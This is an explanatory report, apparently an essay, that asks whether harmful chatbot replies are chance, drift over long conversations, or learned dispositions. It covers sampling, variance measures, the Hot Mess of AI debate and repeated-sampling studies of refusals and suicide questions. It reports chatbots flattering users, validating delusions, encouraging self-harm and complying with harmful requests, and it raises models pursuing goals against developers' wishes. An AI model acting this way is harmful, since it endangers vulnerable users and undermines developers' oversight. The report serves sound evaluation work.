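# Harmful chatbot incidents: random error, drift over long conversations, or learned disposition?

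## What does it mean to call a harmful chatbot reply random, drifting or dispositional?

Some conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have ended in harm, or in a claim of harm, after the chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, agreed with a delusion, or gave dangerous medical advice. These events are usually called incidents. The company tends to respond that no system is perfect, as OpenAI did when eight US states sued it in October 2026 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Its accusers say it built the product to behave this way. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the states' complaints describe a chatbot that OpenAI designed to be agreeable.

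The company's answer suggests an occasional lapse in a product that mostly behaves well, while the states' answer suggests a built-in tendency to give harmful replies. A third possibility is that safeguards hold at the start of a conversation and weaken as it goes on. Telling these apart requires knowing something about how a chatbot produces a reply, because chance enters at one particular step.

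### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until the company releases a new version. The model generates each reply from its context, which consists of the company's instructions, any stored memory about the user, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. It has no other record of earlier turns.

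The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. This is called sampling, and it is why two people who send identical messages can get different replies. An early token can determine much of what follows. A reply to a dangerous question will most likely continue as a refusal if it opens with an apology, and as an answer if it opens with "Sure". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers also screen messages and replies with automated classifiers, so what reaches the user depends on those filters as well as on sampling.

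A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates. Suppose only two openings are possible, and at T = 1 the safe one has a probability of 99% and the harmful one 1%. At T = 0.5 the harmful opening falls to about 0.01%, and at T = 2 it rises to about 9%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the harmful opening never appears. A low temperature does not guarantee safety, however, because if the harmful opening had a probability of 60% at T = 1, it would appear every time at T = 0.

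The probabilities themselves come from training, which has three main stages:

- **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. It picks up facts and styles of writing, harmful ones included.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitates example replies that show how an assistant ought to answer.
- **Preference training.** Developers adjust the model towards replies that people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, rate higher.

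Each of these stages shifts the probabilities of replies rather than installing a rule such as "never describe a method of suicide", so a reply that training has made very unlikely usually remains possible. Training can also make an unwanted reply more likely. The main suspected cause of chatbot incidents is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this means saying something false or harming the user's interests.

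### One quantity, three patterns

The failure rate, p, is the share of replies that are harmful when the same model version is given the same context many times. It depends on the content of the context (c), the turn number (t) and the model version (v), so it can be written p(c, t, v). Strictly speaking, t is already part of c, since a context at turn 80 contains 79 earlier exchanges, but separating them lets us ask whether length matters apart from content.

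A **random failure** is a harmful reply from a context where p is low, with no pattern in where such replies occur. If p is one in a thousand, a user who asks for the reply again will almost certainly get a safe one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observe that resampling often fixes language models' errors in this way. A low rate can still hurt many people, since at one in 100,000, ten million replies would include about a hundred harmful ones.

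**Drift** is a rise in p, the probability that a given reply is harmful, as the turn number grows. The rate has to be per reply because a longer conversation has more chances to include a harmful reply even if p stays constant. If p is always 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Harm that clusters in long conversations is therefore not enough to establish drift.

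A **disposition** is an increase in p that results from training and appears across many users and conversations whenever some trigger is present. The trigger might be a user who confidently states a false belief and asks for confirmation. A disposition doesn't require wishes or intentions; a loaded die has a disposition to land on six. Outsiders can test for the pattern by sending messages with and without the trigger. Tracing it to training is harder because that generally means comparing versions of the model from before and after a training stage, and companies rarely release those versions.

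Some invented figures show how the patterns differ. Each cell gives the failure rate for one kind of message at one point in a conversation.

| Pattern | Neutral message, turn 1 | Neutral message, turn 80 | Trigger, turn 1 | Trigger, turn 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Drift | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Disposition | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Disposition that needs a long conversation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

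### Why the classes overlap

In the table's third row, nineteen of every twenty people who send the trigger get a safe reply. Replies are sampled, so chance affects whether even a strong disposition shows up in a given reply. A company such as OpenAI could truthfully say that the same message usually gets a safe answer, even if a plaintiff could also truthfully say that training had made the harmful answer fifty times as likely. A single transcript can't show which row applies, because a harmful reply is possible under every row.

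Drift is systematic. If p climbs predictably with the turn number, the climb is a property of the model version, and training either produced it or failed to prevent it. Drift differs from a disposition in that p follows the conversation's length rather than its content, but in real conversations the two grow together. By turn 80, a user may have described a breakdown, named a plan and received dozens of sympathetic replies. A rise that looks like drift may therefore be a disposition whose triggering content accumulates over 80 turns, as in the table's last row.

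A random failure can also start a systematic change. If the model happens to sample a harmful reply at turn 12, that reply becomes part of the context for turn 13, and the model may then produce more replies like it. Only the first harmful reply would be a random failure in that case.

"Random" is the most provisional of the three labels, because a finding of "no pattern" depends on which patterns investigators have looked for. If they vary the topic but never the user's tone, they will mistake a disposition triggered by tone for random failure.

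The label also affects how many incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If one disposition lies behind fifty reports, there is a good case for recording a single failure that harmed fifty people. There would be less reason to group fifty random failures, since they would share no trigger.

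### The same line in older fields

Measurement, quality control and functional safety each drew a line of this kind long before chatbots existed. None of their versions transfers whole.

The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". The rest is systematic error. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error, and its readings may also scatter a little from one weighing to the next. Weighing the same object repeatedly under fixed conditions reveals the scatter. The equivalent for a chatbot is replay, which means giving a logged conversation to the same model version many times. Hägele and colleagues apply the distinction between random and systematic error to language models. They hold a model fixed, generally draw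 at least 30 samples per question, and split the error into squared bias (the part that stays the same) and variance (the part that changes). They call variance as a fraction of total error "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 (always the same error) to 1 (no consistent error).

Ideas about measurement error do not fully apply to harm. Random measurement errors generally average out to zero, but even many safe replies do not offset the harm to the person who received a harmful one. Bias also has to be measured against a correct value, and a message from someone in distress has no single correct reply. Hägele and colleagues face the same problem with open-ended safety questions, so they treat bias as not well defined there and report only how much the answers vary.

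High variance within a single context also cannot rule out a disposition, so the evidence for one has to come from comparing contexts. If a harmful reply scores 1, a safe one scores 0, and the target is 0, then the average score in a single context is p, the probability of a harmful reply. Squared bias is p², variance is p(1 − p), and total error is p. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − p. The invented disposition above, with a 5% failure rate, would score 0.95 and look almost purely random, although its trigger had multiplied that rate by fifty.

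In quality control, the cause of variation also affects who has to act on it. Walter Shewhart, who founded the field's statistical methods at Western Electric, called scatter within three standard deviations of the average "chance" variation, an expected part of the system. He attributed points outside those limits to an "assignable" cause. According to IT Revolution, a publisher on technology management, W. Edwards Deming later renamed these types common-cause and special-cause variation. In *Statisticians Report to Management* (1972), Deming wrote that a worker can respond to a special cause, but common causes are "correctible only by management".

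Even if no system is perfect, a steady low failure rate is common-cause variation, which on Deming's view is the responsibility of those who run the system. A harmful reply can be random and still be the company's responsibility, because the company chose the training, temperature and filters that together determine how often such replies occur.

A disposition fits the scheme less well. It is common-cause in that it belongs to the system and affects every user, but it has an identifiable trigger, as a special cause would. A control chart could miss it. If 1% of messages contained the trigger from the table's third row, the overall failure rate would stay at about 0.15% each day and the chart would show a stable process, even though about a third of all harmful replies came from that 1% of messages. An average over short and long conversations could hide drift in the same way.

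Functional safety, the engineering of systems whose failure can injure people, draws the strictest distinction between random and systematic failures. Its main international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, classifies failures by cause, effect and detectability, according to *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand. Whether a failure is random or systematic depends only on its cause, so a random failure is not necessarily minor. Random failures happen in hardware, typically because a part degrades. Nobody can predict a single random failure with certainty, but the rate may be predictable, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, an industry glossary. The standard defines a systematic failure as one that has a deterministic link to some cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing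 process, operating procedures or the like can remove. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) gives the same definition.

IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, explains that this is because a program that fails on an input will always fail on that input. The chapter argues that statistics still has a place in the study of software, because inputs may arrive at random and so cause failures at random times, even though each input fully determines whether the program fails. Similarly, harmful chatbot replies scattered across millions of users can look random even if the only randomness is in which users send the inputs that trigger them.

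Chatbots break this premise because, at any temperature above zero, the same context can produce a harmful reply once and safe replies the next nineteen times. Two definitions of systematic failure that agree for ordinary software can therefore give different answers for a chatbot. If a systematic failure is one that only a change of design or procedure can remove, every harmful reply qualifies, because no part has worn out. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2015), from the IEC's vocabulary of dependability, instead requires that the failure "consistently occurs under particular conditions", and a reply that appears 5% of the time does not obviously meet that test. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, notes that the standard deliberately ignores probabilities for systematic failure and that the subject is controversial.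 But for a system that samples its output, p has to be a probability attached to a systematic failure.

Drift breaks a different assumption, that the chance of failure doesn't depend on what happened before. The simplest statistical model of software failure, the Bernoulli process, gives every demand on the software the same chance of failure. The chapter on IEC 61508 justifies this by assuming that demands are sparse enough for the software to restart between them. Opening a new chat is roughly such a restart, except for any stored memory. Within a conversation, the chatbot doesn't restart, and each reply depends on everything before it.

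## How can the random part of a failure be separated from the systematic part?

Replaying a conversation from a fixed point gives every new reply the same history. The replies will still differ, and statisticians have two standard ways to interpret the differences. The bias-variance decomposition compares the replies with the one the chatbot should have given. Variance-components analysis compares the variation among replies to one message with the variation across messages, users or models. When the harmful reply is rare, both methods can make a learned tendency look like chance.

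### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The bias-variance decomposition needs a score for each reply and a target, which is the score a correct reply would get. Call the score Y, the target y*, and the average score over many repeated samples m. The error is the average squared distance between score and target. The distance for any single reply has two parts:

Y − y* = (Y − m) + (m − y*)

The part in the first bracket is the gap between this reply and the chatbot's own average. The part in the second is the gap between that average and the target. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(Y − m)(m − y*). Over many samples the cross term averages to zero, because replies above and below the average cancel out while m − y* stays the same. That leaves:

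error = variance + bias²

In the classical version, statisticians train a model repeatedly and study how its predictions vary. Hägele and colleagues vary only the input examples and the sampling, which is closer to what a chatbot's users experience.

If a harmful reply scores 1, a safe reply scores 0, and the target is 0, the mean squared error equals the failure rate p, because squaring a 1 or a 0 doesn't change it. The bias is also p, so subtracting its square leaves a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives the error-incoherence of 1 − p stated earlier. Hägele and colleagues use the same arithmetic for coding tasks, where each test of the program passes or fails.

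Error-incoherence for a set of prompts is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. If p is the failure rate for each prompt, this is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of p. If we pick one of the chatbot's harmful replies at random and replay its context once, error-incoherence is the probability that the new reply is safe.

### Chatbots with the same failure rate

Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 20 prompts many times, and each gives harmful replies 5% of the time overall. Chatbot A fails 5% of the time on every prompt, while chatbot B always fails on one prompt and never on the other 19. Summed over the 20 prompts, the error is 1 for both. A's variances add up to 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95, and dividing this by the total error gives an error-incoherence of 0.95. B's result on a given prompt never varies, so its error-incoherence is 0.

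So far the measure works as intended. Rerunning the prompts that produced harmful replies would give mostly harmless replies from A but only harmful ones from B. Running each prompt only once would not distinguish A from B, since both would produce about one harmful reply in 20.

Chatbot C fails 20% of the time on five prompts in which the user asks it to confirm a false belief, and never on the other 15. Its overall failure rate is again 5%. All its failures follow this trigger, and if training produced the tendency, C has a learned disposition. Yet its error-incoherence is 0.80, so by that measure its failures would count as mostly random.

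If a chatbot fails less than half the time on every prompt, its error-incoherence will be above one half, whatever the cause of the failures, and will rise as the failures become rarer. Cutting a harmful tendency from 5% of replies to 0.5% would raise the chatbot's error-incoherence from 0.95 to 0.995, so the safer version would look more random.

Experiments suggest that training can produce this kind of scatter. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 short questions, 20 times each. Another model then sorted each set of answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took the same position every time it was asked who it was, while a version trained on other researchers' data to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The two versions differ only in that extra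 training, so the training caused the inconsistency. The training also lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics by 16 percentage points, so some of the scatter may be general damage rather than a specific tendency. Either way, a test that attributed the variation to chance would have missed its cause.

Consistency doesn't prove safety either. The 16 ordinary commercial models in the same study each held to a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. One question came from a user who had drunk four beers and wanted to drive home, and another from a user who planned to leave nursing school to practise reiki, a form of spiritual healing. A model that encouraged both users every time would have scored as perfectly consistent, because the measure doesn't assess whether the position is right. It would also miss most rare failures, since 20 samples have about an 82%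 chance of not including a harmful reply that occurs once in a hundred.

Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may vary its answer because the question has several reasonable readings, or because the model has no preference between the options. A user who asks "how many of these can I take?" might get a dose in one reply and a question about their safety in the next, because the message supports both readings. This variation isn't error, so an investigator who counts it as random failure will overstate the random part.

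### Variation within and between conditions

Finding a trigger requires a comparison across prompts. The usual tool is to repeat each condition several times and split the total variance in two. Within-condition variance is the spread among repeats of the same prompt, and between-condition variance is the spread among the prompts' true averages. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share that lies between conditions:

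ICC = between-condition variance ÷ (between-condition variance + within-condition variance)

An ICC of 1 means that repeats of a condition always agree, so all the variation comes from differences between conditions. An ICC of 0 means that knowing the condition does not help predict the reply. The conditions can be something other than prompts, such as the fictional survey respondents that language models play in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

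The table shows both measures for the three chatbots above and for a fourth, D. Chatbot D fails 5% of the time on ten prompts that contain a trigger and 0.1% of the time on ten that don't.

| Chatbot | Failure rate on each prompt | Overall failure rate | Error-incoherence | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% on all 20 | 5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 100% on one, 0% on 19 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 20% on five, 0% on 15 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
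| D | 5% on ten, 0.1% on ten | 2.55% | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The ICC separates A from B completely and detects some of the pattern in C. It barely detects the pattern in D, even though D's trigger multiplies the failure rate by fifty. This is again because the harm is rare. At a 5% failure rate, the variance among replies to the same prompt is much larger than the variance between prompts. The failure rates make the pattern obvious, since D would give about 50 harmful replies in 1,000 to prompts with the trigger and about one in 1,000 to prompts without it. For rare harm, a tester should report the failure rate in each condition with its uncertainty, and treat both single-number summaries as secondary.

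The ICC is more useful where the outcome is a graded score or a fairly common event. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran each pairing of simulated user and chatbot three times. The ICC for a single run's risk score was 0.75, so most of the variation came from differences between pairings. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC for systems that answer research questions using web search. On the hardest questions in the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between repeated runs of the same question. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.629.

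Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, when the number of tests is limited, using many prompts with few repeats gives a more precise estimate of the average failure rate. If the variance between prompts is five times the variance within them, testing 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten prompts 40 times each. But separating random failures from systematic ones requires repeating each prompt. Their ICC estimates stabilised after 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks, and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. Tests designed only to estimate the average precisely may therefore include too few repeats to show how much of the failure rate is random.

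Unless a test is repeated, random variation can look like a systematic effect. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, warn that single-sample tests mix sampling noise with the effects of the prompt and the model. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in right-or-wrong answers into item difficulty, prompt wording and run-to-run differences. Where it combines the last two, it treats the result as only an upper bound on the effect of wording.

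Haase and colleagues measured the random and systematic parts separately by asking 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each combination. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the prompt for 36%, and repeated sampling for 11%, with the rest due to particular pairings of model and prompt. When the same replies were scored by the number of ideas, the prompt's share fell to 4% and sampling's rose to 34%. A statement such as "a third of the variation is random" therefore applies only to a particular outcome and set of prompts and models. A tester who picked 20 nearly identical prompts would find little variation between them and might wrongly conclude that no particular prompts triggered the failure.

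Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but its verdicts can vary when it grades the same reply again. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this kind of regrading accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores from two such judges. Both were small OpenAI models, and other judges may be more consistent. If an investigator replays a conversation 50 times and grades each new reply once, the judge's variation is added to the chatbot's, making the chatbot look more erratic than it is. Grading some of the replies several times would show how much of the variation comes from the judge and should be subtracted.

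More repeats don't remove every source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes effects that shrink as testers average over more prompts and repeats from the effects of a fixed choice of model, temperature or scoring method, which don't. If the judge applies too lenient a standard of harm, more replays will make the estimated rate of harm more precise, but it will still be too low.

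The ICC can also miss systematic error that the bias-variance decomposition detects. If a chatbot flattered every user in 60% of replies, regardless of topic or tone, there would be no variation between conditions and the ICC would be 0. Its error-incoherence would be 0.40, which correctly shows that most of the error is systematic. Comparing models only with each other can hide systematic error too. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with expert raters. When the researchers compared the ratings with how much pupils learned, the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share biases from similar pretraining. Rating lessons is very different from responding to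 a mental-health crisis, but if an investigator tested a chatbot only against its competitors, a fault common to all of them would likewise look normal.

### The Hot Mess experiments

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, is the largest application of error-incoherence to language models. It examines whether more capable future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving as a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. The study did not include conversations between chatbots and vulnerable users.

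The main experiments used models from the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in several sizes. All of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. There were four kinds of task for them:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
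- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software faults and automatic tests check the result
- questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its training goals
- the same attitude questions without the answer options, so that the model replies freely

The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

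For GPQA and MMLU, the repeated samples for each question came from ten prompts with different sets of worked examples, and each prompt was sampled three times. The variance on these benchmarks therefore includes some sensitivity to the surrounding text, which counts as a between-context effect under the definitions used here for chatbots. The optimiser experiment used a temperature of zero, so all its variance came from different starting points rather than from sampling.

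For multiple-choice answers, the study mainly used a version of the decomposition based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A squared-error version gave similar results. To measure the spread of the free replies, the study turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

The clearest result is that, for the tested models and tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions in the software tasks and the number of steps in the optimiser experiment. Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers split the 30 answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy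 was about the same in both.

The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as size increased. On the hardest questions, they became somewhat less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper also reports a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but these rankings reflect people's impressions and add little to the measurements.

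Two further experiments tried to reduce the variance. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the natural difference between short and long attempts at the same question. Averaging over several answers worked better. The researchers sampled 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. Majority voting relies on the same principle to reduce random failures.

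The paper describes limits that matter a great deal for chatbots. One is the need for a target, and the others concern the two parts into which the paper divides bias. The first part is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they warn that where developers specify the training goal badly, it could come to dominate the error as models get better at meeting that goal.

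Sycophancy falls into this second gap. If people rate agreeable replies more highly, preference training will reward agreement, and a more capable model will learn to agree more reliably. The Hot Mess tasks largely leave this out, so their results cannot support the claim that harmful chatbot replies are mostly random.

### The dispute over the measure

The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected first to the name of the measure. The original version of the paper called it simply "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. A ratio of variance to error does not measure that, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

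RobertM also objected that the ratio ignores how large the error is. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it is hard to see why this should reassure anyone about what the model will do. RobertM also argued that the original presentation overstated the results on model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Finally, the post distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a tendency. A small model that keeps missing the lowest point of a function does so because it can't do the task, not because it has a wrong goal.

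The authors conceded part of this in a first reply made on their behalf. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and its abstract describes the effect of model size as dependent on the experiment. The accompanying blog post now calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

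Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the ratio in a longer reply, while accepting that a broken model with constant output is coherent by this definition. Sohl-Dickstein argued that the measure is meant to describe the errors that remain, separately from how many there are. AI companies already work hard to reduce total error, and the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. If nearly all of a model's error were variance, any unwanted goal it pursued would at least vary between runs, which Sohl-Dickstein thought was a better position to be in.

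That defence is reasonable for a model that might carry out a long plan against its developers' wishes, because such a plan requires consistency. It is weaker for chatbot harm, because a single reply that describes a method of suicide can do damage even if other runs would not produce it. For people who talk to chatbots, the failure rate matters at least as much as how the error divides into random and systematic parts, so publishing only the ratio would leave out important information.

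Later analysis makes the results on model size look less secure. Graham and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the Hot Mess paper's own raw data. Both findings can be true because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a small model has squared bias of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.50 against the small model's 0.25. It is more incoherent by this measure even though its answers are more predictable.

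The result on reasoning length is more reliable, but its explanation is uncertain. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one, in which case the extra scatter would come from the questions rather than from any weakness in the model. The model may also reason for longer when it is already undecided. The experiment did not manipulate what made one attempt longer than another, and the paper says it does not explore the mechanism.

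The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that variance lumps together failures that need different repairs. In the first, a model loses track of important information from earlier in its context. In the second, it fails to ask for information it needs, and in the third, it has what it needs and still chooses badly. The post proposes testing for the first by putting the crucial information back in just before the decision and seeing whether the behaviour changes. It predicts that lost information accounts for most of the variance in the hot mess paper, but offers no experiment. The test would suit chatbots. If a user mentioned a suicide attempt at turn 5 and got a dangerous answer at turn 60, investigators could replay turn 60 with and without a reminder of the attempt.

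### Reasoning length and conversation length

The Hot Mess paper measured length as the number of tokens a model writes before one answer, or the number of actions it takes on one task, so it did not test whether chatbots become erratic in long conversations. In its tests, the question stays the same and nobody interrupts. In a conversation, the user adds new material at every turn, reacts to what the chatbot has said, and may steer the exchange away from where it began. A chatbot can also reason briefly at turn 80 or at length at turn 1.

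Drift is a rise in the failure rate, which is different from a rise in error-incoherence. In the Hot Mess comparison, error-incoherence rose even though accuracy was about the same for long and short reasoning. When each reply is either harmful or safe, error-incoherence falls as the failure rate rises. If the failure rate climbs from 0.1% at turn 1 to 2% at turn 80, error-incoherence drops from 0.999 to 0.98. A monitor that looked for rising incoherence would record a slight improvement while harmful replies became twenty times as common.

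Investigators can still fix a context and sample from it repeatedly, but in a long conversation the result depends on where the replay begins. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of endorsing a user's delusion at turn 12, and its chance of giving a harmful reply at turn 40 is 50% if it endorsed the delusion and 1% if it didn't. An investigator who restarts many conversations from turn 12 will find harmful replies at turn 40 about 6% of the time, and an error-incoherence of 0.94. An investigator who replays only turn 40 from a transcript containing the endorsement will find a failure rate of 50%.

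Both figures are correct, but the endorsement is one more chance event in the replay from turn 12 and part of the fixed context in the replay from turn 40. A company that reports either figure should therefore say which turn its replay started from. An investigator with the full log can do better by replaying from several turns to find where the failure rate jumps.

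## How often does the same message get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time?

Testers usually measure this by sending the same message many times, each time in a new chat with no history. In these tests, chatbots gave most messages the same kind of reply every time, either safe or harmful. The rest got a mix of both, as did some messages that had looked safe until testers sent them thousands of times.

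### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested four fairly small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent each one to each model 20 times. The 20 runs used four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the sequence of random draws. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

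A request "flipped" at a given temperature if its five replies didn't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

These figures overstate how often a safe reply turned into a harmful one, because many flips were between a refusal and a hedged answer with warnings. Counting partial answers as refusals cuts the share of requests that flipped over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies, possibly because sampling at that temperature produced less coherent text. But *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that the failure rate of another small model, Gemma 3N, rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. The effect of temperature on harm therefore seems to depend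 on the model and on what the tester counts as a failure.

The topic mattered more. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Fifteen requests are too few for a firm conclusion, but the average flip rate is clearly a poor guide to the replies users in crisis get.

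Larsen also calculated that a single test of Llama 3.1 8B would match the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Those runs mixed temperatures, which lowers the figure. With the temperature fixed, a single test matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Matching the majority is a weak standard for safety, because a request that gets one harmful reply in 20 still has the majority label "refusal", and a test that produces a refusal counts as correct.

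Larsen found 454 pairs of request and model with at least one fully compliant reply, and the median number of attempts needed to get one was two. If a model complies with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, so a median of two means that in about half of these pairs the model complied roughly half the time or more. Those models failed often on those requests, and chance determined only which attempt succeeded.

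### Why replies vary at temperature zero

At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for only 73% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The seed should make no difference at this setting, because the software always picks the most likely token.

The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

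Servers process several users' messages together in a batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the shape of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The rest of the reply then continues from a different word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and the blogger Willison (2025) both report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changing server load as the main reason for this variation. A user may therefore get a different reply because of how many other people were using the service at that moment, and an investigator who replays the conversation on a quiet server may never see that reply.

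Rounding is unlikely to overturn a firm refusal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 and mainly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeat runs at temperature 0 changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts on whether a model had refused. Larsen's figure of 7.8% is higher partly because Larsen used three labels and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 occurred because the judge labeled identical replies differently.

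### Suicide-related questions asked 100 times

The best-known repeated test of commercial chatbots comes from Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. In 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low to very high.

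The three models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* All three always declined the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the risk level made no statistically detectable difference to the odds of a direct answer. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

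As with chatbots A and B in the earlier example, we can't tell chance from a pattern using only an average such as 78%, so we need a rate for each question.

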